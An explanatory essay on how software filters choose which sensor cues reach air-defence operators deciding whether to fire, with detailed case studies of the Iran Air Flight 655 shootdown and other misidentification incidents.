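# Choosing what an AI system shows and hides when a human must decide whether to fire

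## The decision, the data and the filter

Air defence protects ships, aircraft and places on the ground from air attack. Much of the work is identifying approaching objects. In the hard cases, a warship's radar detects an aircraft flying toward the ship that the crew can't identify, and they have a few minutes to decide whether it is an airliner, a friendly military aircraft or an attacker. The operator is the person who identifies the aircraft or authorises fire; sometimes a separate commander gives the final order.

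The ship's sensors collect far more data than the operator can read in that time, so software helps choose what to show. A filter, or filtering agent, is any software that determines which sensor data and inferences reach the operator. It withholds the rest or moves it to a lower level of the display, where the operator has to look for it. A filter can be anything from a handful of fixed rules to an AI agent.

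In 1994, Dennehy, Nesbitt and Sumey reported in *Real-Time Three-Dimensional Graphics Display for Antiair Warfare Command and Control* that US Navy surveillance often reached beyond 300 nautical miles and might detect more than 100 aircraft at once. The usual display was a flat map on which each aircraft's symbol showed its position, speed, heading and identity, but not its altitude. To read the altitude, the operator had to "hook" the aircraft by selecting its symbol with a trackball and pressing a button for a panel of text.

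An aircraft at 450 knots covers 50 nautical miles in under seven minutes. If an operator took ten seconds to hook each aircraft and read its data (an invented figure, for scale), checking 100 aircraft would take almost seventeen minutes. Some selection is therefore unavoidable, even on a display with no clever software. In this case, the designers had put altitude one button press away.

### From radar returns to a track

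*Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* (Hew, 2017) distinguishes radar from video cameras. A camera shows roughly what a person standing in its place would see. A radar transmits radio energy and receives what bounces back. An algorithm infers that an object exists when the returned energy is concentrated enough in space, time and frequency, and the symbol on the screen depicts that inference, which may be wrong.

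A single radar detection gives little more than a position and a time. On each new sweep, software matches the new detection to the previous one. After several matches, the software has a track, which is a running record of one object's position, speed, heading and often altitude. Ships and aircraft in the same force then exchange their tracks so that everyone works from a common picture. Two ships may have opened separate tracks on the same aircraft, so the system also has to match those tracks and combine them.

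When people speak of showing an operator "raw" data, they nearly always mean tracks. By the time the operator sees a track, software has already classified a signal as a real object and matched it to an earlier detection.

### Asking an aircraft to identify itself

A radar track does not identify the aircraft. Early radar operators in the Second World War saw friendly and enemy aircraft as identical blips, so engineers developed identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator on the ship or ground station sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Radar works on any object that reflects enough energy, whether or not its crew cooperates, while IFF works only if the aircraft carries a functioning transponder that replies.

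The IFF mode is the type of code in the reply. Military and civil modes overlap because civil air traffic control adopted the military technology in the 1950s.

| Mode | What the reply carries | What an operator can infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A two-digit mission code | Probably a military aircraft |
| 2 | A four-digit code for the individual unit | Probably a military aircraft |
| 3 (civil name: A) | A four-digit code that an air traffic controller assigns | An aircraft under air traffic control, civil or military |
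| C | Pressure altitude | Height, according to the aircraft's own instruments |
| S | A fixed 24-bit address for one airframe, with other data | A particular registered aircraft, if the address is genuine |
| 4 | A reply to an encrypted challenge | A friend with the right key |
| 5 | The encrypted successor to Mode 4, with position data | A friend with the right key |

Older documents write Modes 2 and 3 as Mode II and Mode III. The meaning of a reply in either mode depends on who is flying nearby. Hew notes that Iranian military aircraft regularly used Mode II in the Persian Gulf in 1988, so an American crew that received a Mode II reply had reason to think it came from an Iranian warplane. A Mode III reply was only weak evidence of a civil aircraft, since military aircraft used that mode too. An unencrypted code also proves little about an adversary who wants to deceive, because the crew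 of a hostile aircraft can set a civil code as easily as an airline crew can.

Encryption deals with that trick, but a friend can still go unrecognised. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a report from the Pentagon's operational test office, describes the purpose of Mode 5 as secure, line-of-sight identification of friendly platforms that carry an IFF transponder. Each of those conditions can fail. The friend may be behind a hill or below the horizon, its transponder may have failed, or its crew may have loaded the wrong key. An airliner has no military key, so it can never pass a Mode 4 or Mode 5 check, and a light private aircraft may have no transponder of any kind.

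A missing reply therefore leaves the aircraft unidentified. It removes one way of showing that the aircraft is a friend, but it doesn't show that the aircraft is an enemy. The Air, Land, Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002) sets out joint procedures for the American services in situations that hinder the use of Mode 4. DOT&E describes Mode 5 as one component of the identification process on Patriot missile batteries, warships with the Aegis combat system and airborne radar aircraft.

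A genuine reply can also appear beside the wrong track. DOT&E's account of Mode 5 testing up to 2009 listed false targets, track swapping and reliability below the required threshold. The system was still under development, so these faults are weak evidence about the sets in service now. The hazard predates Mode 5. Hew describes a display that placed IFF replies next to a selected aircraft's symbol while the interrogator was probably still pointed at a different patch of sky. This is the likely but never officially confirmed source of the military code that the crew of USS *Vincennes* attributed to Iran Air Flight 655 before shooting it down.

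### The other cues

A cue is a piece of information that an operator uses to judge what a track is or intends. Some cues come from IFF. Dennehy and colleagues list those that come from the track itself: range, heading, altitude, speed, whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, and what it is flying over.

Speed can rule out some identifications. For example, a track at twice the speed of sound is not an airliner. Speed is much less useful in the middle of the range, because a fighter can cruise at an airliner's speed.

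The altitude trend looks more promising, since an aircraft that has just left an airport normally climbs and one lining up a low attack may descend, although airliners also descend to land. The trend was also the hardest cue to extract from the displays that Dennehy and colleagues wanted to replace. The operator had to hook the track, remember the number, hook it again and compare, possibly with dozens of other tracks on the screen. They warned that a decision maker without altitude in plain view may fill in a value that suits the situation, and may then find it hard to give up even when the real number arrives. Their evidence is thin. They cite a study of airline pilots who had twice as much difficulty with altitude in text beside a flat map as with altitude drawn into a perspective view, and they acknowledge that the result does not carry over directly to a naval display. Still, if they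 are right, hiding an item can mislead the decision maker as well as slow them down.

Another cue is a track's position relative to commercial airways. Their prototype drew the airways as transparent strips over the map, on the reasoning that a track inside one is more likely to be an airliner. However, airways are public, so a hostile pilot can follow one.

Two further cues come from outside the track. The ship's receivers can pick up an aircraft's radar emissions, and specialists can often identify the type of radar from the signal. An airliner's weather radar, for example, differs from the radar a fighter uses to aim missiles. An aircraft with its radar switched off gives no such signal. The ship's crew can also radio the aircraft and ask it to identify itself or turn away. A clear answer and a change of course may show that the aircraft is not a threat. Silence is ambiguous, because the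 pilots may be listening to air traffic control on another frequency, or may hear the call and not realise it is meant for them.

The value of each of these cues depends on the surroundings. A descent 20 miles from a busy runway is almost useless for judging whether an aircraft is hostile, but the same descent toward a ship over open sea is considerably more useful. Statisticians express this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the aircraft is hostile divided by its probability if it is not.

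### Four things a filter can do

A filter between the sensors and the operator can omit an item, rank items, merge several into one label, or recommend an action. Real products combine these functions. *Automated C2 systems enable maximum situational awareness*, an undated marketing page from the Swedish defence company Saab, advertises software that compares a track's movement with civil data to determine whether it is a regular passenger aircraft or a military intruder. According to the page, the software also displays all tracks, issues warnings and can recommend specific actions. The page gives no error rates.

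Omission is the easiest to picture. The altitude reading behind a button press is a mild case, because the operator knows it exists and can fetch it. An item the operator does not know about is in practice unavailable.

Ranking keeps everything available and changes the order in which people look at it. Dennehy and colleagues described a prototype that ranked all tracks by the threat they posed to the force and used the ranking to direct the officers' attention. With 100 aircraft and seven minutes, the officers may not look at the ones near the bottom.

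Merging replaces several cues with one conclusion, such as "airliner" or "assumed hostile", usually shown as the colour or shape of a symbol. This leaves the operator the least to read, but it also hides any conflict between the cues. For example, one track may have a civil code, a steady climb and a position inside an airway, while another has a civil code, a descent and a course straight for the ship. A filter that weights the code heavily may label both "airliner" and show the operator two identical symbols.

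A recommendation goes a step further, from what the object is to what the operator should do about it.

The standard framework, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Omitting items belongs to the first stage, as does ordering them by a simple property such as range. Merging items belongs to the second, as does ranking tracks by threat, which requires analysing them. Recommending belongs to the third. The fourth stage, here the launch of a weapon, is outside the filter. As Hew points out, the model also covers the sensor that infers objects from radar returns, so the automation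 begins well before anything reaches a screen.

A navy can truthfully say that a human makes every decision to fire if the model's third stage is manual, even when software has done nearly all the work of the first two. The operator is free to decide, but must do so using a picture that somebody else composed.

The model is weaker as a prediction of how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex systems, agree with an earlier critic, Kaber, that models of this kind may fail to describe what operators in such systems really do, and that teamwork and trust matter as well as individual information processing. An air-defence team on a warship, where many people talk to each other under stress, is the sort of setting they have in mind. The four stages are useful for locating what a filter does, but experiments are needed to find out how it affects the operator's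 judgement.

### One aircraft, four presentations

Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, offer a compact example. An adversary is known to have faked IFF replies. A large, slow aircraft with a civil identity appears on what seems to be a hostile approach, and there is little time. They list four ways for a system to present it:

1. Declare the aircraft hostile and provide a weapons lock.
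2. Declare it friendly and open a radio channel to warn it.
3. Offer a ranked list of recommended options.
4. Display the raw information.

The cues conflict by design. Size, low speed and the civil code suggest an airliner, while the approach suggests an attack. The history of faked replies makes the code much weaker evidence of an airliner, but doesn't make it evidence of hostility. Declaring the aircraft either "friendly" or "hostile" hides this conflict. The "hostile" declaration is more dangerous because it comes with a weapon ready to fire, whereas the "friendly" one comes with a radio call, which takes some seconds but may produce a new cue.

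Feldman and colleagues object to ranked options, a seemingly reasonable compromise, because an operator who gets used to them "simply becomes a rubber stamp". The operator may weigh the list carefully the first few times. But if the right option is at the top often enough, the operator starts to pick the top one without weighing anything, and time pressure makes this worse.

The objection is strongest against an accurate system. Suppose the top option is correct 98 times in 100. An operator who always approves it will have almost the same record as one who checks every time, so neither the operators nor their superiors will easily notice that the checking has stopped. Their results differ in the other two cases, and an airliner on an odd course could plausibly be one of them.

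Feldman and colleagues propose that people the operator knows should train the system for the current deployment, as "mentors", so that the operator can trace a ranking back to somebody's judgement. This would help an investigator afterwards, but its value to the operator during the decision is doubtful, because knowing that a respected colleague shaped the ranking seems at least as likely to encourage quick approval as to prevent it. Their case is also a thought experiment. They did not test the four displays on operators, so support for their prediction has to come from experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

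The fourth presentation avoids the objection, but with 100 tracks and seven minutes, the operator has too little time to use it. Feldman and colleagues leave out an option between the third and the fourth. Without giving a verdict, the filter could show a few chosen cues for this one aircraft: slow, large, civil code, closing on the ship, faked codes reported in this area. A bad selection of cues could mislead as badly as a wrong label, but the operator would be able to see the conflict between the cues.

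### Two ways to be wrong

An operator can err by firing on a protected or friendly object, such as an airliner or an allied aircraft, or by failing to fire on an attacker in time. Dennehy and colleagues wrote that the Navy's orders were to prevent the loss of American forces while inflicting no damage on noncombatants. They thought this was hardest close to the shores of both friendly and hostile countries when there is no open fighting. Commercial traffic then mixes with military aircraft and possibly a concealed attacker, and the defences may have only seconds to react to an antiship missile.

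For a given set of cues, reducing one error increases the other. An operator who demands more proof before firing will hit fewer airliners but also stop fewer attackers. Better information can reduce both errors, and a filter can increase both by hiding the one cue that would have distinguished an airliner from an attacker. Judging a filter therefore requires counting both errors, because a filter that labels every doubtful track hostile will miss very few attacks, even if it leads operators to fire on many airliners.

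Someone also has to choose the filter's settings, and may have to do so long before any aircraft appears. Feldman and colleagues report that on Aegis ships, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the coming mission before each deployment and prepares packages of automated and semi-automated behaviour, which the captain can activate. The board members know the mission, but they have to guess which situations will arise. Alternatively, engineers could fix the display for all missions, the operator could call up items as needed, or an AI agent could choose during the engagement. The question is which items a filter should show in each scenario, and which of these people or programs should decide.

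## The investigation of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser carried Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced air-defence system at the time. Its computers recorded what the radar and the IFF equipment picked up, so investigators could compare the sensor record, second by second, with what the crew remembered seeing.

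Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The volume also contains reviews by two of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, who disagreed about how much the errors mattered. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), writing as director of the Navy's history office, retells the events and adds details that the first public version left out. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, ran a separate inquiry. According to the *Excerpts From Report of ICAO Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989), the airliner's crew was properly qualified and showed no sign of being unfit to fly.

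Fogarty's analysts could not recover display data from the tapes for the captain, his air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer, so the evidence for what those three were looking at is mostly their own testimony.

### Seven minutes

*Vincennes* and the frigate USS *Elmer Montgomery* opened fire on Iranian gunboats at 10:13 Iran time, after one group of boats had shot at a helicopter from *Vincennes*. According to Cox, both ships had crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders. The gun battle lasted throughout the airliner's flight. The times and positions below come from the Department of Defense record. Times are converted to Iran time, and distances are in nautical miles from *Vincennes*.

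| Time | The airliner, as recorded | Aboard *Vincennes* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:17 | Takes off; radar detects it at 47 miles; Mode III reply, code 6760 | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots | The identification supervisor looks at the airline timetable |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet, 303 knots | First radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots | The supervisor reports a Mode II reply and a possible F-14 fighter; a gun jams and the ship turns hard at 30 knots |
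| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, about 350 knots | The captain tells his superior that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, 360 knots | The captain holds fire and has a fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Soon afterwards, operators report that the aircraft is descending; the captain decides to fire |
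| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | Two missiles leave the ship and hit at 8 miles and 13,500 feet |

Captain William Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard that the track might be a threat. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats, in a dark room where the screens flickered and books fell off the desks as the ship turned.

He also had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April, intelligence reports warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit USS *Stark* the year before. Airliners were common, with at least 1,775 airline flights passing through Oman's control centre in a single week that July, but American ships in the area had seldom challenged one. In the month before the shootdown,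 they issued 150 challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

### From the sensors to the captain

The next table shows how seven cues moved through the ship. It is based on the Department of Defense record, except for the timetable check, which Cox describes.

| Cue | What the sensors recorded | What the screens showed | What the crew believed | What the captain heard |
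| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFF mode | Mode III, code 6760, throughout; no Mode II from this aircraft | Mode III in the main system; Mode II, code 1100, at least once on a separate IFF panel | The aircraft had sent a code that Iranian F-14s used | Mode II, an F-14 |
| Altitude trend | A continuous climb to 13,500 feet | Current altitude as a number on individual consoles; no altitude on the large screens | A climb at first, then a descent | Correct altitudes until about 15 miles, then a descent |
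| Speed | A gradual rise to about 385 knots | A number on the consoles; a speed line on the large-screen symbol | Some later recalled 445 or 450 knots | Increasing |
| Airway | Inside the airway, 3.4 miles from the centre line | A single line with no width, on the air-warfare adviser's large screen | Off the path that airliners kept to | It had veered toward an attack position |
| Timetable | Not a sensor reading; take-off came 27 minutes late | Nothing; the schedule was a separate document | No airline flight matched | No match, but one officer called out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) |
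| Radio silence | No reply to any warning | Nothing; this came by voice | The pilot was ignoring the warnings | It was not answering |
| Radar emissions | None from an F-14's radar or from the Airbus's weather radar | No detection | Perhaps an F-14 with its radar off | No emissions |

Speed could hardly have shown whether the aircraft was an airliner or an F-14, even if everyone had read it correctly. In Fogarty's figures, Airbuses climbed at 350 to 370 knots and cruised at 450 to 460, while Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 and reached 500 to 550 when intercepting other aircraft. The airliner's true speed was, if anything, slightly closer to that of a patrolling F-14 than to that of a climbing Airbus. The incorrect figure of 445 knots was close to an Airbus's cruising speed. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe,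 in the first public account, put the aircraft at more than 500 miles per hour, which the newspaper called characteristic of a warplane. Five hundred miles per hour is about 434 knots, which is below an Airbus's normal cruising speed.

Sources disagree slightly about where the crew could see the aircraft's speed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet*, published before the inquiry's release, reported that the large screens showed neither speed nor altitude. Fogarty's description of the screens supports this only for altitude.

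The airway was 20 miles wide where the airliner was flying, but the large screen showed it as a single line, which the operators had drawn slightly too far west. Rogers had seen airliners keep close to the centre of the airway, so an aircraft more than three miles off it looked odd to him. A strip of the correct width would have shown the aircraft well inside the airway. Crowe thought this was a minor point, because airways covered more than half the Gulf and an attacker might choose to fly in one. He was probably right, but the single line made a position that was weak evidence of an airliner look suspicious.

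Flight 655 was scheduled to leave at 09:50 Iranian time but left at 10:17. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence had a sailor check the timetable, and the sailor did not find the flight. Cox attributes this partly to the darkness, the time zones and the delay. His account uses a clock half an hour behind Iran's, apparently the ship's, which puts the takeoff at 09:47. A sailor who forgot the time difference would therefore have found the 09:50 departure to Dubai, so the mistake must have had another cause, perhaps an error in converting the time or a misread line.

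The airliner's silence looks far less suspicious given how the ship was calling it. Cox counts seven warnings from *Vincennes* on the military distress frequency, three on the civil distress frequency and none on the air traffic control frequencies. Airliners do not monitor the military frequency, and Fogarty thought that the pilot, busy with the climb and two sets of controllers, probably was not listening to the civil one either. The cruiser's warnings gave a course, a speed and an altitude, but not the four-digit transponder code that a pilot would recognise as his own. *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that ICAO found only one challenge specific to this aircraft, and that *Vincennes* had no means of hearing the airliner talk to air traffic control. In the Department of Defense timeline, the frigate USS *Sides* issued a challenge quoting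 the airliner's code, 6760, a minute before the missile launch.

An Iranian P-3 patrol plane had answered a challenge at 10:18 and promised to keep clear. The airliner did not answer, though the warship's crew would have assumed that an airliner was more likely to reply than a military aircraft. Answering could also be risky for airline pilots. In June, a British Airways crew had obeyed a turn ordered by another American warship near Dubai and immediately come dangerously close to another airliner.

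The absence of radar emissions was also ambiguous, because the three American ships detected neither the F-14 radar that would have identified a fighter nor the weather radar that would have identified an Airbus.

### A reply from the wrong place

The Mode II report did more than any other item to turn an unknown aircraft into an F-14. On the Department of Defense reconstruction, it came about in five steps:

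1. The identification supervisor hooked the track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds.
2. The hooked symbol moved toward the ship with the airliner. The range gate of his IFF panel, meaning the zone from which the panel accepted replies, stayed near Bandar Abbas, because an operator had to move it by hand.
3. A military aircraft at the airfield answered the interrogation in Mode II. The air that day had formed a duct, a layer that traps radio waves near the surface and carries them beyond the horizon, so even a parked aircraft's reply could have reached the ship.
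4. The panel showed code 1100 while the supervisor had the airliner hooked. He told the other stations that he had a Mode II reply and a possible F-14.
5. Another operator typed "F-14" as the track's label on the large screen.

After the fifth step, anyone who looked up saw the conclusion but neither the code it was based on nor the separate Mode III reply that the main system was still receiving.

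Some of these steps are better supported than others. The tapes establish that the main system received only Mode III from the airliner, and the manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus with Mode II equipment. Fogarty cited "analysis of the data" on the supervisor's console actions as evidence that the range gate was stationary. The third step is an inference. Fogarty wrote that any of several military aircraft could have sent the reply, and Crist said that nobody could verify the source. Hew, who follows a 1996 analysis by the psychologist Gary Klein, is reasonably cautious about which aircraft replied but seems too cautious about the gate. Fogarty also mentioned possible confusion with an Iranian aircraft that was sending Mode I, code 11, but that aircraft took off at about the time of the missile launch, so it cannot explain a report made at 10:20.

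The crew could have caught the mistake with the ship's equipment. The ship's main system attached each IFF reply to a track before displaying it, whereas the supervisor's panel could display a reply that did not belong to any track. After the Mode II report, the tactical information coordinator, who passed air reports to the other stations, interrogated the airliner again and got only a Mode III reply, but he remained convinced that it was an F-14. Military aircraft also used Mode III, so the crew did not see the second reading as contradicting the first.

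A code known from Iranian F-14s is strong evidence that an aircraft is an F-14, provided that the code came from that aircraft. Attaching it to the wrong track did so much damage because it seemed to settle the aircraft's identity, whereas an ambiguous cue would have changed few minds.

### Track 4474

*Vincennes* first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474. USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft as 4131. According to Hew, the system merged the two tracks and kept the number 4131. It later gave 4474 to a different aircraft, which was descending and accelerating over the Gulf of Oman at the time.

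According to his 1992 memoir, Rogers asked at about 10:22 what 4474 was doing. He presumably meant the aircraft coming toward him. On this account, at least one crew member typed in the four digits and read off data for a different aircraft, which Cox identifies as a US Navy jet returning to its carrier. Cox gives the answer as "TN 4474 is descending, speed 450 knots".

Cox states the mix-up as fact, but the evidence does not establish it. In *The Vincennes Incident*, Roberts and Dotterway (1995) used Fogarty's unclassified data and offered the exchange of track numbers as one possible explanation for the reports of a descent. The tapes give this explanation some support. During the relevant minute, an operator on *Vincennes* hooked track 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Forty seconds later, the number dropped out of the system.

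That speed is very close to the 445 knots that the identification supervisor remembered and that *Vincennes* reported the same evening. The airliner's recorded speed was never near 445 knots. The altitude fits less well, because the crew reported 7,800 feet, not 11,900. Fogarty traced one supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet to a reading 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the wreck was falling. On this evidence, the track-number theory explains the false speed better than the false descent.

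Fogarty concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred, because two separate tracks never shared one number on the data link. This finding does not rule out the theory, which requires only that Rogers used an old number after it had moved to another aircraft. The system could have been handling both tracks correctly at the time.

### A climb reported as a descent

The main system's altitude data were correct from take-off to impact. The airliner was at 11,230 feet at 16 miles and had climbed to 12,950 feet at 10 miles. But the consoles showed only the current altitude, among about a dozen other items such as range, bearing, course and speed. An operator could see a climb only by comparing successive readings.

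During the last minute, the tactical information coordinator called out ranges and altitudes on a crowded voice circuit whenever he found a gap. According to Crist, the coordinator reported an aircraft losing 1,000 feet per mile. The captain's air-warfare adviser had a console in front of him that would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, but he passed the report on without looking. He told the investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers usually left the consoles to people better trained to read them, and his own display was set to show the gunboats.

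Crowe called the altitude error the most puzzling of the day, and the inquiry never reconciled the reports with the tapes. The track-number theory may explain the error. Two Navy medical officers suggested another explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which someone certain that an F-14 is attacking may unconsciously fit the data to the attack he expects. Fogarty adopted this as an opinion, but it is difficult to test after the event.

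He also suggested a more mundane explanation, that the coordinator may have read out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes, or may have confused the two figures himself. The reported rate of descent fits this explanation closely. As an aircraft approaches, its range falls from 11 miles to 10 to 9, and anyone who takes those numbers for thousands of feet will hear a descent of exactly 1,000 feet per mile. The match doesn't prove what the coordinator did, but it shows how easily correct numbers on this kind of display could give a false impression of a trend. An arrow or the word "ascending" would have been much harder to confuse with a range.

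### Would a better display have prevented the launch?

Three senior officers drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Crist thought that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this report alone was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack. He added that without the F-14 label the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have engaged if he had relied only on the data in his combat system. Fogarty's hypothetical changes more than adding an altitude trend would, because it also removes the Mode II reply.

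The sequence of events gives Crowe some support. Rogers announced his intention to fire at 20 miles while the altitudes reaching him were still correct and rising. But when the aircraft reached 20 miles, he waited because nobody had detected a fighter's radar, even though his superior had agreed to his firing and his adviser had recommended it. He gave the order 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. By then the aircraft was also almost too close for his missiles to be of use, so we cannot tell from the timing how much the report influenced him and how much the shrinking distance did.

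David Carlson, the captain of the nearby USS *Sides*, heard the same F-14 identification. He had his fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft and got no reaction, although a military pilot, unlike an airline pilot, would probably have had a receiver that warned him of the radar. Cox writes that Carlson concluded it was an airliner from the lack of reaction, the steady climb and the absence of fighter emissions. The Department of Defense timeline omits the climb and lists somewhat different reasons, which were that the aircraft would not pass close to *Sides*, an F-14 had little ability to attack ships, there were no emissions, and earlier flights had been harmless. The comparison with *Vincennes* is rough because Carlson was outside the gun battle and the aircraft was not coming toward him. He assumed that *Vincennes* had better information and did not pass on his assessment.

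Showing speed more prominently would have done little, for the reasons already given. Showing an altitude trend on the large screen might have helped more. If the screen had read "ascending", the captain and his adviser would have had a good chance of noticing that the descent reported on the circuit was wrong, and a moment's doubt might have been enough to stop the launch. But the doubt might not have lasted. The coordinator called a descent while his own console showed a climb, and a crew that believed the aircraft was an F-14 could have explained a climb as a fighter gaining height before its attack. The aircraft would still have been unidentified, silent and heading for the ship. The record supports only the conclusion that an altitude trend might have prevented the launch.

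### "As designed"

Fogarty found that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed". The press took this to mean that the crew was at fault, as in Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. Crowe added that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that people still had to judge this.

Critics of the display accept that the radar was accurate. Hew, who uses the case to argue about a commander's moral agency, objects that the system linked the IFF code to the radar symbol only because they were close together on the screen. He compares the reused track number to a "dangling pointer", a programming fault in which a reference stays in use after the thing it referred to is gone, and which nobody notices because the program does not crash.

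The two positions are compatible, because a range gate that stays where an operator left it is working as designed. In its own recommendations, the Navy conceded much of the criticism. Fogarty asked for an option to display altitude on the large screens and for a way to make the IFF panel's gate follow the hooked track. Crowe wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and the captain to have a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, promised changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and a generation of research on command displays followed.

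The adviser should still have looked at his own console. But Fogarty also noted that the Navy had designed its identification tools mainly for the open ocean. Unknown aircraft closing on a warship in the Strait of Hormuz were often airliners that had just taken off, which is seldom the case over the open ocean.

The accident shows that accurate sensors are not enough. The Mode II code was probably a genuine reply from a military aircraft, and if the track-number theory is right, track 4474 really was descending at about 450 knots. Neither reading belonged to the aircraft approaching the ship. A filter that places a reading beside a track implies that the two belong together, and the operator needs some way to check this. A designer cannot learn from one accident how often such errors occur, or whether altitude would be the item to show in the next engagement.

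## Other engagements in which a different item mattered

After Flight 655, an altitude trend seemed the obvious addition to a warship's display. Whether the display should always show it depends on how often it would have helped in other engagements. Seven more cases, from 1987 to 2026, allow a rough comparison. In each, someone acted on a wrong belief about what an object was or what it was about to do. For all but the most recent, we can name an item that would have corrected the belief, and ask whether any sensor had picked it up and whether the operator could see it.

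### A known aircraft with an unknown intention

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 of its crew. The crew already knew from other American units that the aircraft was Iraqi, so a perfect IFF system would have added nothing. Nobody on the frigate was alarmed at first, because Iraq was at war with Iran, not with the United States, and Iraqi jets often flew down the Gulf to attack Iranian tankers.

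The crew needed a sign of the pilot's intention. At 22:09 the captain had a radioman ask the aircraft to identify itself, and a minute later he learned that it had locked its fire-control radar onto his ship. The jet fired its first missile from 22 miles away, which gave the frigate roughly two minutes at an Exocet's speed, and its second from 15. The crew had armed their decoys but did not launch them, left the close-in gun on standby and never pointed their own fire-control radar at the jet as a warning. The lock-on was the decisive cue, and it reached the captain, but too late or with too little emphasis to overcome the belief that Iraqi aircraft were harmless. A filter that merged the cues into a label such as "Iraqi, not hostile" would have made this worse, while one that raised an alarm at any lock-on, whatever the label, might have gained the crew some time.

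### Friendly symbols on another screen

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots believed they were attacking Iraqi Hinds, which are Soviet-designed attack helicopters. The Air Force's accident board interviewed 137 witnesses, so we know unusually well who had which information.

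The pilots interrogated the helicopters in two IFF modes. They got no valid reply in Mode 1, where the helicopter crews had set the wrong code for the zone. In the encrypted Mode 4, they got a friendly reply for a moment and then nothing. The board never found out why the equipment had failed. Since a missing reply proves little, the brief friendly reply should have counted for more than the silence after it. A display that shows only the latest result discards the friendly reply. Keeping it on the screen with the time since it arrived might have made the pilots more careful, although a brief reply can also come from another friendly aircraft in the same direction.

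The pilots then flew past to look at the helicopters. The leader passed 500 feet above them and 1,000 feet to one side, flying at 450 knots while they flew at 130. If he came up from behind, he closed the last 3,000 feet in under six seconds. The Black Hawks carried American flags, but their fuel tanks, on stubby side mounts, resembled a Hind's wings, and nobody had told the pilots to expect Black Hawks. The leader called out two Hinds. His wingman answered "Tally 2", meaning only that he saw two helicopters.

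Meanwhile, the crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft controlling the air traffic, had the decisive item in front of them. The helicopters had vanished from their screens at 10:12, when they flew into the mountains. A surveillance officer flagged this with a blinking arrow on the senior director's screen, but the director took no action and the arrow disappeared automatically after one minute. At 10:21 a controller, who thought the helicopters had landed, removed their friendly symbols with the director's approval. This was decluttering, the dimming or removal of items that somebody judges unimportant. A minute later the lead pilot reported a radar contact, and the controller replied that he had none there. By 10:25 IFF returns had appeared at that spot, and friendly symbols were back on the director's screen. Nobody told the pilots, who fired at 10:30.

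### A landing aircraft on a missile's path

American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado, returning on the night of 22–23 March to the air base in Kuwait that the battery was guarding. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) retells the two inquiries and reports that the battery classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, and that the battery's crew fired in self-defence. Both airmen died. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) summarises the findings as faults in the identification logic, procedures and equipment.

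The software classified objects partly by flight profile, meaning how their altitude, speed and heading changed. The profile was a poor guide here because an aircraft landing at the base descended toward the battery's radar, as a missile aimed at that radar would. A friendly IFF reply would have distinguished the two, but the American investigators thought the Tornado's IFF was probably not working. The lead Tornado landed safely after the same trip, which is consistent with a fault in one aircraft but doesn't prove it.

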